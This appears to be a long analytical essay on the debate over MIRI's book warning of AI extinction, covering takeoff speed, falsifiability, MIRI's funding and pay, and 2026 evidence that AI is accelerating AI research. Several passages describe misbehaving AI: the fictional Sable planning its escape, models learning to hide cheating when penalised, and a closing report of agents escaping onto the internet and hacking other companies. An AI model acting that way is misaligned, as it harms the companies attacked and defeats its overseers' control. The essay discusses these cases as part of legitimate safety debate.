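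The book does answer the charge that it assumes a single dominant AI. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to attack, and in the supplement they called the question of one AI or many "a hard call". This is a real change from the lone project that Yudkowsky described in 2008. But if there are many AIs, he and Soares have to assume that nearly all of them are misaligned and would cooperate against us. Mowshowitz thought competition would make matters worse by leaving developers less time for safety, which is plausible but isn't evidence that every AI would join the attack.

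### No second attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler compared the alignment problem to landing a probe on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed in 1999 because its designers hadn't foreseen everything. Yudkowsky and Soares call the central difficulty "the gap between before and after". People can test their ideas only before the gap, on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after it.

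Collier thought that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Barnett and colleagues asked why there should be such a sharp gap. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, the engineered humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations in between to notice and correct problems. They argued that AI developers already work this way. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI released its models, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and the models became far easier to control.

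In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares had compared slow progress to raising dragons. They argued that someone who enslaves young dragons will get roasted when the dragons grow up, whether that happens quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues replied that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would help.

Harms offered a better analogy. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Previous space flights have taught engineers a great deal, but if this mission fails, everyone dies. He argued that people would likewise get one attempt at aligning an AI that could take over the world, however much they had learned from weaker ones.

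This answers Collier's sentence as she wrote it, because the first failure with such an AI would be final however fast or smooth progress was. But the asteroid example also shows a gap in the argument, since engineers who had learned enough from earlier flights might well deflect the asteroid. To conclude that alignment will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to argue that people will learn too little from weaker systems, which doesn't follow from having only one attempt.

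Collier accused Yudkowsky and Soares of thinking that studying today's AI can't teach us anything. Harms called this a misreading and pointed out that they describe interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, as heroes. He thought Yudkowsky would say that current work is insufficient, not irrelevant. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, made the same correction to MacAskill in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

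In the comments, MacAskill asked "how one can be so confident" that the work will be insufficient. He suggested that researchers might have help from AIs of roughly human ability, and might gain time by restricting misaligned AIs or making deals with them. He said he still hadn't seen the case for ruling all of this out. The correction clears MIRI of holding an absurd view, but does not justify its confidence.

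The story of Sable shows why that defence is hard to make. A company called Galvanic sets Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable plans its escape during that time. Harms said that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately kept an intelligence explosion out of the story until the AI controlled the planet, to show that their argument didn't need one. Collier granted this, but thought Sable still seemed to acquire new abilities and ambitions overnight.

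A commenter argued that Collier had misread the story. The commenter said that Galvanic's engineers had given Sable three technical improvements, and that earlier versions had probably had similar thoughts but hadn't been capable enough to act on them. Collier had already replied to this kind of defence. She argued that if Sable is only a stronger version of existing models, studying the failures of those models should help people contain it, and if it is something quite different, the story does contain a discontinuity.

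Harms partly accepted the second possibility. An AI that couldn't take over might never think seriously about doing so, because the thought wouldn't be useful to it, and the first dangerous AI might then be the first to scheme in earnest. But he said it might not be, and called this "a hard call". His uncertainty is reasonable, and it supports extreme caution but not the conclusion that failure is nearly certain, because if the first dangerous AI resembled its predecessors, people would have had years of relevant practice.

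So the claim that people get one attempt no longer depends on a fast takeoff. But MIRI still needs either a discontinuity or some independent reason to think people will have learned too little by the time they make that attempt.

### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Barnett and colleagues thought the book's main fault was that nobody could test its theory. They argued that a theory about training is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". They didn't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't predicted that models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, but later said this was compatible with their theory.

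Yudkowsky and Soares gave a partial answer in the supplement, where they wrote that language models are a noisy source of evidence. Developers trained them first to imitate people and then to act like friendly assistants, so a model that says it is friendly may only be repeating what it learned to say. Barnett and colleagues replied that you could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Poisoning everyone is one of many possible motives, but you shouldn't take it seriously without specific evidence.

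The comparison is a little too easy. We know a lot about why people bake for their colleagues, and nobody has trained the colleague over and over until he looked generous. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for their theory and good behaviour as almost none against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that you give the theory a 50% chance. If it is true, there is a 90% chance of seeing alarming incidents like the six in the supplement, and if it is false, the chance is 60%. Seeing the incidents should raise your estimate to

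0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

But if there had been no incidents, your estimate should have fallen to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

So if the incidents count as evidence for the theory, their absence would have to count against it. If models are too noisy for their good behaviour to be much evidence, the incidents aren't much evidence for the theory either, unless they would have been very surprising without it. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that the incidents looked "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts", which would be more convincing if they had written down beforehand what the theory ruled out. MIRI's staff hadn't answered this objection when Christiano raised a version of it in 2022, and the supplement doesn't either.

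The objection is strongest against the claim about what training produces, since researchers can study that today. It is weaker against the claim that there is no second attempt, because nobody can safely test what happens after a failure that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues also make the untested assumption that patching faults will keep working on systems that can resist it. They have better evidence for this than MIRI has for the opposite, but all of it comes from systems too weak to take over.

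### From danger to near-certainty

A reader could find every premise plausible and still not share MIRI's confidence. Suppose you think each of the four is 90% likely to be true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, you would have to be almost 99% sure of each premise. Gary Marcus had made a similar point about the many unlikely steps in the Sable story, and Mowshowitz replied that a superintelligence would have backup plans if one of the steps failed. He was right about the story, but the argument itself has no backup if one of its premises fails.

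Bensinger argued that people don't need such certainty to oppose a race to superintelligence, because it is hard to be more than 90% confident that the race would end well. MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he had not argued against one. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and wanted people to try many technical and political measures at once. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bensinger's reply quoted MacAskill's complaint that the proposed ban "distracts from the suite of concrete technical and governance agendas". Harms said that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

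In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris liked much of the book and was sympathetic to its claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with techniques like today's. But he had "a huge problem with equivocating" between this claim and the book's unqualified title. You might get from one to the other by assuming that the world will look much as it does now when superintelligence arrives, but he thought that was doubtful.

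For judging pace, this is the most important gap in the argument. If "present understanding" is one of the conditions, you can accept the thesis and still expect alignment research to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligence. To rule that out, Yudkowsky and Soares need a view about how much will change before then, and their old expectation of a fast takeoff would supply one. MacAskill's best guess was that once AI fully automated AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He gave a much larger intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance, and thought this forecast might explain much of why he was more optimistic than some researchers.

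Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Jeffrey Ladish, who defended the book against other parts of Collier's review, said this had turned out to be "quite wrong", and that AIs between those levels might be able to help with alignment research. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was still more right than wrong, since the gap would probably last years, not decades. But he said even months could make a big difference if people used them well.

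## December 2025 to June 2026: Donors, salaries and the charge of paid pessimism

Three months after the book came out, MIRI asked the public for money for the first time in six years. It hoped to raise $6 million by the end of December 2025 and got a little over half of that. Early in 2026 two donors gave it another $12.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI now worked mainly to warn people about superintelligence, so its income depended on donors who wanted that warning spread. Around the same time, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether MIRI's leaders could afford to stop warning people.

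### Who has paid for MIRI

Yudkowsky says MIRI had one main financial supporter in 2001, who had backed it because it meant to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. MIRI stayed small for a long time. Donors gave it $756,000 in 2010 and $1.6 million in 2015, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

Open Philanthropy then became MIRI's largest funder, although it doubted the value of MIRI's research. Those doubts had kept its 2016 grant small, and it had also worried that a bigger grant would look like a strong endorsement. By October 2017 it had made other grants in the field and was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, and it aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that a committee set the size of a further grant by combining its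 members' judgements. After the 2020 grant, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of MIRI's budget for two years.

Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, announced Open Philanthropy's partnership with Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Delo was later due to pay $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, but Open Philanthropy dropped that plan after he faced legal charges. The money came instead from its main funders, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

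In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI tokens that it sold for $15.6 million, its largest gift ever. The gift's one condition, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), was that MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it a year through 2024 and had to keep the rest for 2025. Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million that month without warning. MIRI relied largely on this money for the next four years.

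| Date | Gift or event | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2015 | All contributions from early backers | $6.6 million | ProPublica |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, for one year | $0.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $1.0 million | MIRI |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy, over three years | $3.75 million | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $2.65 million | Open Philanthropy |
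| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $7.7 million | MIRI |
| 2020 | Two smaller grantmakers | $0.4 million | MIRI |
| May 2021 | The same anonymous investor | $15.6 million | MIRI |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | MIRI |
| 2020 to November 2025 | No fundraiser | None | MIRI |
| End of 2024 | Reserves | $16 million | MIRI |
| End of 2025 | Projected reserves before new gifts | $10 million | MIRI |
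| December 2025 | About 350 individual donors | $1.8 million | MIRI |
| December 2025 | Matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | MIRI |
| January 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | MIRI |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | MIRI |

A few donors have provided most of MIRI's funding. MIRI's tax filings report a total of about $61.6 million in contributions between 2010 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's four grants equal 24% of that sum, and the two gifts of May 2021 equal another 32%.

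The latest round was even more concentrated. It came to

1.8 + 1.6 + 2.9 + 10 = 16.3

million dollars, of which Moskovitz gave about 61% and the 350 or so individual donors about 11%. Even among those individuals, around fifty gave roughly $5,000 or more. MIRI's median projection for its 2026 budget was $8 million, so the whole round would pay for about two years of work, and the individual donors' share for less than three months.

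The book was a bestseller, but MIRI said that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned. The fundraiser attracted 195 new donors, but they gave only about $0.7 million, which was 38% of what individuals gave and roughly 4% of the round. If MIRI is shaping its message to raise money, the people it needs to please are a few rich donors, at least one of whom has known its views for a decade.

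MIRI would have met its reserve target without Moskovitz's gift. It aims to hold two years of spending in reserve, which meant $16 million, and the projected $10 million plus $6.3 million from other donors would have covered that. His money lets MIRI hire more people and try more ambitious projects, but MIRI will depend on him more once it has salaries that only a gift of that size can cover.

MIRI also has some say in what kind of donor it attracts. When a forum reader asked for a list of its projects and what each had cost, a MIRI employee answered that MIRI wanted donors who would pay for unusual experiments without an exhaustive case for each one. The employee said that people who wanted to buy a specific, measurable result should give MIRI less. This is a sensible way to fund work that will usually fail, but it also means that MIRI relies on the donors least likely to check whether it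 is right. Open Philanthropy did check in 2016, and MIRI missed out on a much larger grant as a result.

### Money that arrived before the verdict

Until 2021, donors paid MIRI to do alignment research, which gave it a financial reason to say that its own research, or at least someone's, was promising. Its leaders were losing hope while they had this incentive to sound hopeful. In December 2020, about eight months after announcing the largest grant it had ever received, MIRI told its supporters that its main programme had largely failed.

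The cryptocurrency gifts came five months after that admission and six months before MIRI published Yudkowsky's remark that the outlook was "incredibly grim". MIRI described the gifts as contributions to its research. There is no sign that anyone planned to delay voicing pessimism in public until MIRI had the money, though a cynic could read the timing that way. The money may well have made it easier for MIRI to be candid, since it no longer had to persuade anyone that its next project would work.

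MIRI stayed pessimistic about AI alignment from 2022 to 2024, even though donors were giving it little money to do so. Over those three years it received $3.4 million in contributions and spent $18.7 million, so new gifts covered about 18% of its costs. The low contributions don't show that its message put donors off, because MIRI wasn't running fundraisers.

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

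The frontier lab Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had led its first big investment round, of $124 million in 2021, and that Moskovitz had taken part. The announcement does not show how much of their stakes the two men still own.

Those stakes could now be enormous. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was worth $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. At that valuation, an early investor who still held 0.1% of the company would have a stake worth $965 million, nearly a hundred times what Moskovitz gave MIRI. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would presumably destroy much of that stake's value.

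So it is hard to believe that either man funds MIRI to make himself richer. One commenter on the forum described a less direct motive that many people attribute to AI companies, that talk of danger attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. That might explain why a company would talk about risk in general, but it is a poor reason to pay for a campaign to shut the company down.

The investments are weaker evidence that MIRI is right. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic can easily afford to give $10 million to its fiercest critics. He may think, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016, that MIRI is probably wrong but that somebody should make its case, or he may want to hedge.

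Donors can also give MIRI an incentive to warn even if they don't profit from the warning. People who think alignment is going well have little reason to fund MIRI's campaign, so its donors will mostly be people who think it isn't. If MIRI announced that the problem looked manageable, even disinterested donors might decide that their money would do more good elsewhere. This version of the charge of paid pessimism is more plausible than the claim that rich people are paying MIRI to be pessimistic.

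### The dispute over pay

The argument on the forum began when someone reposted the essay by Barnett and his two co-founders at Mechanize. A reader suspected motivated reasoning, because the three run a company that would profit if people worried less about AI. Another commenter replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. The commenter wrote that if they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, the money would probably stop and they would lose their jobs.

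The figures are right. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, lists $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares. Earlier filings collected by ProPublica show how their pay changed.

| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | All contributions to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $112,040 | $66,250 | $1.6 million |
| 2018 | $125,000 | $93,333 | $5.5 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million |
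| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, the year MIRI turned to public communication, and MIRI gave no reason for the increase in its filings. This looks bad, but the raise can't have produced his pessimism, because he had called the outlook grim two years earlier, when he was paid about $166,000. In 2024 MIRI paid him slightly more than it received from all its donors combined, so his salary came out of savings, most of which dated from before the communication campaign.

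MIRI has also paid this much for research, so these salaries weren't simply a reward for pessimism. In 2021 it paid Edward Kmett, a programmer recruited for its new research programme, $599,902, more than three and a half times what it paid Yudkowsky that year. In 2024 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant earned more than Soares, although MIRI had given up on the work of Garrabrant's team.

The commenter who raised the subject didn't believe the accusation. They later explained that they disliked charges of motivated reasoning because anyone can make them against anyone, and that they had made this one against MIRI to show how easy it was. They thought nearly everyone in the debate was sincere. Much of the thread was still about the salaries, and the commenter regretted that this had drawn attention away from the essay's claims about alignment.

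### What it would cost them to change their minds

A salary gives someone a reason to keep a belief only if changing the belief would leave them worse off. The financial part of that loss is

loss = present pay − pay in the best job available afterwards

Soares might earn more if he left MIRI. A commenter who had once interned there wrote that OpenAI offered a safety researcher a starting salary of between $310,000 and $460,000, and probably about another $500,000 in shares. At the bottom of that range, without the shares, Soares would gain about $73,000 a year by leaving. Another commenter thought Soares could return to the software industry after a few weeks of study.

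Yudkowsky's case is less clear. The critic thought his experience wouldn't transfer to other work and that he lacked the skills for even a junior technical job at a leading AI company. Others thought he could earn as much by writing, or do mathematical research somewhere else. He would lose nothing by changing his mind if his best alternative paid $600,000, but would lose $450,000 a year if it paid $150,000. Nobody in the thread had good evidence for either figure.

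One commenter went much further and guessed that a sincere endorsement by Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, because talented people who share their fears would agree to work there. Another commenter called this close to nonsense. A third said they would happily bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for an endorsement. They estimated that one would be worth around $440 million to Meta, assuming it would make a tenth of Meta's top AI staff 10% more productive for ten years. All of these numbers are guesses. A company also couldn't simply buy the endorsement, since it would be worthless once people learned the company had paid for it.

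These comparisons assume that MIRI's donors would abandon Yudkowsky if he became more optimistic. The former intern doubted this, arguing that Yudkowsky could say extinction was unlikely and turn to a subtler problem, such as whether AIs would still respect human rights a million years from now. Donors who shared his general outlook might keep giving, and he would be closer to mainstream opinion. This seems plausible for a research group, but less so for an organisation that has just raised $16.3 million to press for a halt.

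### Yudkowsky's reply

Someone in the thread recalled that a donor had specifically asked for Yudkowsky to have enough money that he could say AI wasn't dangerous after all and shut MIRI down. Yudkowsky corrected the details, saying he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and that it did not come through MIRI and had nothing to do with his salary. As he understood it, the donor partly wanted him to have enough savings to feel freer to "speak my mind or change my mind", after years in which MIRI hadn't paid him very much.

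This was a clever gift, because a person who doesn't need their income has less reason to fear losing it. Another commenter put the gift at about $1 million, but had at first confused it with Yudkowsky's salary. Even a few years' living expenses would weaken the claim that he can't afford to change his mind.

The gift can't protect him from his other losses, such as having to tell his readers and allies that he had frightened them for nothing. It also covers only him. MIRI employed 28 people during 2024, and no donor is reported to have given the rest of them savings so that they could disagree with MIRI's message.

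Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be necessary, and said so to the supporter who had been paying MIRI to rush ahead with AI. In the early 2020s he declared that technical work on alignment wouldn't finish in time. He wrote that, judging by this history, "I would not be out of a job" if he had to change course again.

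The 2001 change is good evidence of honesty, because he told his main funder that the plan the funder was paying for might be dangerous. The second change also put MIRI's funding at risk. But both times he became more worried about AI, and his donors stayed loyal. That shows they will keep supporting him when he becomes more alarmed. It tells us much less about whether they would support him if he became less alarmed, which is what the charge of paid pessimism is about.

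### Money or social circles

Matthew Barnett called the claim that money had influenced Yudkowsky's views "very weak", although he had just co-written a long attack on MIRI's book and his own motives were under suspicion. He guessed that Yudkowsky could make $600,000 a year another way if he searched even moderately hard.

Barnett thought the charge was more plausible against him than against Yudkowsky, because he stood to make far more money. He defended himself by arguing that his views came before the financial incentive, an argument that also helps MIRI. He had been arguing against AI risk in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023, and as far as he remembered, he had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before he co-founded Mechanize. A reader replied that this showed he wasn't lying, but not that his reasoning was unbiased.

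Barnett believed that people overestimate how much money influences opinions like these, and that the people around us influence them far more. He drew a comparison with billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. One person's vote or essay almost never changes the tax they pay, so they can hold whichever opinion they like at very little cost. The economist Bryan Caplan has made this argument about voters.

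The comparison works better for Barnett's readers than for Yudkowsky, who is paid by an organisation whose message he largely writes. A billionaire who changes his mind about tax keeps his fortune. But Barnett's main point seems right, and it makes the problem harder to solve. A donor could replace Yudkowsky's salary, but nobody could replace his circle of friends and admirers if he decided they had been wrong. One commenter noted that some circles see him as something of a prophet, and thought this mattered more to him than the pay.

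It is also difficult to test, because MIRI reports salaries to the tax authorities every year but nobody records whose good opinion its staff would lose. The social pressure doesn't all point towards pessimism. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, has gone to work for Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Her brother Dario, who runs the company, was one of the four advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI's research. The people who have paid for MIRI's work and judged it are therefore close to a company that thinks it can build powerful AI safely. If Yudkowsky mainly wanted to please rich and influential people he already knew, he could have moved some way towards their view.

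### Incentives at the AI companies

Employees of frontier labs have far more money at stake than anyone at MIRI. A hypothetical 0.01% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $96 million at the June valuation, or 160 times Yudkowsky's annual salary. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, many staff seem to believe that the company will be worth even more, and buyers have reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell. Someone in this position has a strong reason to hope that alignment is manageable and that no government orders a halt.

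Many of them plan to give much of the money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and Daniela Amodei told Fortune that the company might make choices that seem to conflict with its purely commercial interests. The pledge reduces what the founders personally stand to gain, but a fifth of a large stake in a company worth $965 billion is still a fortune. It may even give them a nobler reason to want the company to grow, because a person who hopes to spend billions of dollars on good causes will find it painful to conclude that the work producing the money should stop.

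Some of that money may go to AI safety groups, which would then have their own reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. MIRI would be an awkward choice for such donors because it wants governments to stop the company's main work. If MIRI's leaders were mainly motivated by money, they would probably raise more by calling for careful regulation than by calling for a halt.

None of this makes MIRI unbiased. If readers suspect that lab employees are too optimistic, they have reason to trust the employees' reassurances less, but not to trust MIRI's warnings more.

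A comment in the thread pointed out that everyone in this dispute earns more if AI is important. The same people would earn much less if they held equally strong views about malaria or factory farming. MIRI can't raise money to stop superintelligence unless donors think it might arrive soon, and Anthropic can't justify its valuation unless investors think something similar. MIRI and the labs have opposite incentives when they estimate how much alignment work remains, but both gain if people believe little time is left. Their agreement that little time is left is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one of them stood to lose from it.

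### What pay can explain

Pay doesn't explain how MIRI's leaders came to be pessimists. In 2014, Soares gave humanity only a 5% chance of adequate safeguards. MIRI paid him $66,250 in 2015, soon after he left a job at Google. Yudkowsky was worried about alignment before MIRI had much money to pay anyone.

A MIRI employee who came to think that alignment was going well would have to leave or keep taking a salary to spread a message they no longer believed. Most honest people would leave, which adds to the selection effect among MIRI's staff and may help explain who still works there. Higher salaries make it more tempting to put off asking whether alignment is going well.

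Money also affects how widely a belief is heard and how often anyone tests it. MIRI's projected 2026 budget of $8 million included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on how governments could enforce a halt. MIRI still paid for "a small amount" of its own alignment research. It wanted to hire one person to measure which arguments worked on the public and another to follow developments in AI and how people responded to them. With a budget like this, MIRI will find out quickly if its audience stops listening, but it will probably take longer to notice if alignment research goes better than it expected.

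## 2026: Whether MIRI's verdict has responded to new evidence

In April 2022, Yudkowsky claimed it was "obvious at this point" that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). MIRI's leaders still thought so in 2026, but by then people had much more evidence to check the claim against. AI had begun to speed up AI research, Anthropic had reported some success in automating alignment work, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other companies' computers.

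### AI speeds up AI research

Until the autumn, an outsider could reasonably doubt that a takeoff had begun. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. In September it estimated that the best score had risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In the spring, Todd had looked at a run of quick releases by Anthropic in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it "too early to tell". One of the new models, Mythos, was far better at hacking, but it was a single case, and Anthropic might have produced it through an unusually large increase in computing power that the company couldn't sustain.

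METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, then spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen of its staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. People who looked only at public models could easily miss the speed-up, because Anthropic hadn't released its strongest ones.

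METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It thought most of it came from Anthropic's use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but admitted that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much extra help researchers would need to produce one. She works at METR but took no part in the study. An AI's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to contribute one unit of growth and compute still does, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total:

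2 × (1 + 1) = 1 + 3

Cotra used a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × E)

With the same E, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which pushed Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used its best internal model thought they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. If the acceleration causes further acceleration, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain.

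Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had doubts of its own. The speed-up might apply only to "well-specified" tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for giving AI the credit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

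In 2018, MIRI gave a similar reason for withholding its own research, and outsiders again have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR is at least a more credible source than Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and had a strong incentive to appear to be advancing quickly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

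### How this compares with the old forecasts

Yudkowsky set a test in 2008: smooth progress to average human ability, by an AI with little insight into its own workings, would count somewhat against him. Something close to that happened. Agents could already do programming tasks that take people hours by October 2025, when METR says the speed-up began, and developers had got them that far largely by adding computing power and data.

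His stricter test was whether AI would surpass very smart humans smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. Nobody can judge that yet. AI had solved many open problems in mathematics by late 2026, but McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, wrote that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

Christiano's 2018 forecast, in which AIs that are mediocre at research come before excellent ones and competitors stay close together, fits events better so far. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI resembles the lone project in a basement. Anthropic used its AI mainly as an assistant. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

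But a takeoff that starts gradually can still finish very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year AI will be much better than humans at almost everything. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, since he had always expected AI to improve AI, and many specialists underestimated how soon it would. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. The credit is small because Yudkowsky gave no date in his 2008 argument and had in mind a far faster pace than METR measured.

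MIRI and its friends are also no longer alone in assuming a fast takeoff. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay against MIRI's book, discussed the question with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap wasn't huge and that society needed a plan in either case.

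Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that many of those who aren't worried about extinction expect AGI within a few years but think it will change the physical world slowly. She proposed measuring the speed of change by how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, robotics or chemistry will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. METR's measurements come from benchmark scores at one company, so they don't settle how quickly the physical world will change, or Collier's objection that bioengineering takes slow experiments.

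### Whether alignment research speeds up too

Faster AI progress leaves less time, but AI may speed up alignment research as well. Suppose alignment needs W more years of work at the old pace, and superintelligence was T years away at the old pace. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast and alignment research s times as fast, alignment finishes first when

W / s < T / c, which means s / c > W / T

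For illustration, if W is 15 years and T is 10, alignment research has to speed up one and a half times as much as capabilities research. If capabilities research doubles its pace, alignment research must triple its own, because doubling it would still be too slow. Someone whose pessimism rests on the pace of research therefore needs to know s, but METR measured only something like c.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an encouraging study in which automated researchers, AI systems doing alignment work, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This suggests that AI can already help with part of the work. But somebody had already identified those failures, and mitigating them may fall well short of removing them. Success with ten known failures is also little evidence about the problems that Yudkowsky expects to appear only once an AI can hide them.

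METR's caveat about well-specified tasks points to the same limit. AI is good at raising a score, but researchers studying an AI that may be deceiving them lack a score they can trust. Christiano gave an example in lectures that November, reprinted with an introduction in Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, so a fall in detected cheating could mean that the model is more honest or that it hides its cheating better. Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. The research centre he leads is working on a theoretical backup plan, similar in approach to MIRI's old research, in case today's methods fail completely.

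In August, Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that the companies' safety teams are like alchemists who install fume hoods in the laboratory. The hoods help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. On this view, the ten mitigated failures are improvements of the same kind, and mitigating a hundred would be no more encouraging.

The comparison fairly distinguishes reducing today's accidents from solving the problem MIRI worries about. But it assumes the point in dispute, that current alignment methods are hopeless. We know that about the potion, but nobody knows it about these methods. The comparison is also more pessimistic than MIRI's own theory, because Yudkowsky's textbook from the future would contain methods that work, while no textbook would have helped the alchemists make the potion. Some of what the alchemists learned about handling substances was also useful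 to later chemists.

### Agents that broke their limits

On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) described in *One Year Closer* how agents at OpenAI had got out onto the internet from May onwards and had begun hacking other companies by July. They wrote that OpenAI disclosed this only towards the end of July, and that outside investigators showed in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Anthropic admitted to similar incidents, which Shapira (2026) discussed at the time in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*.

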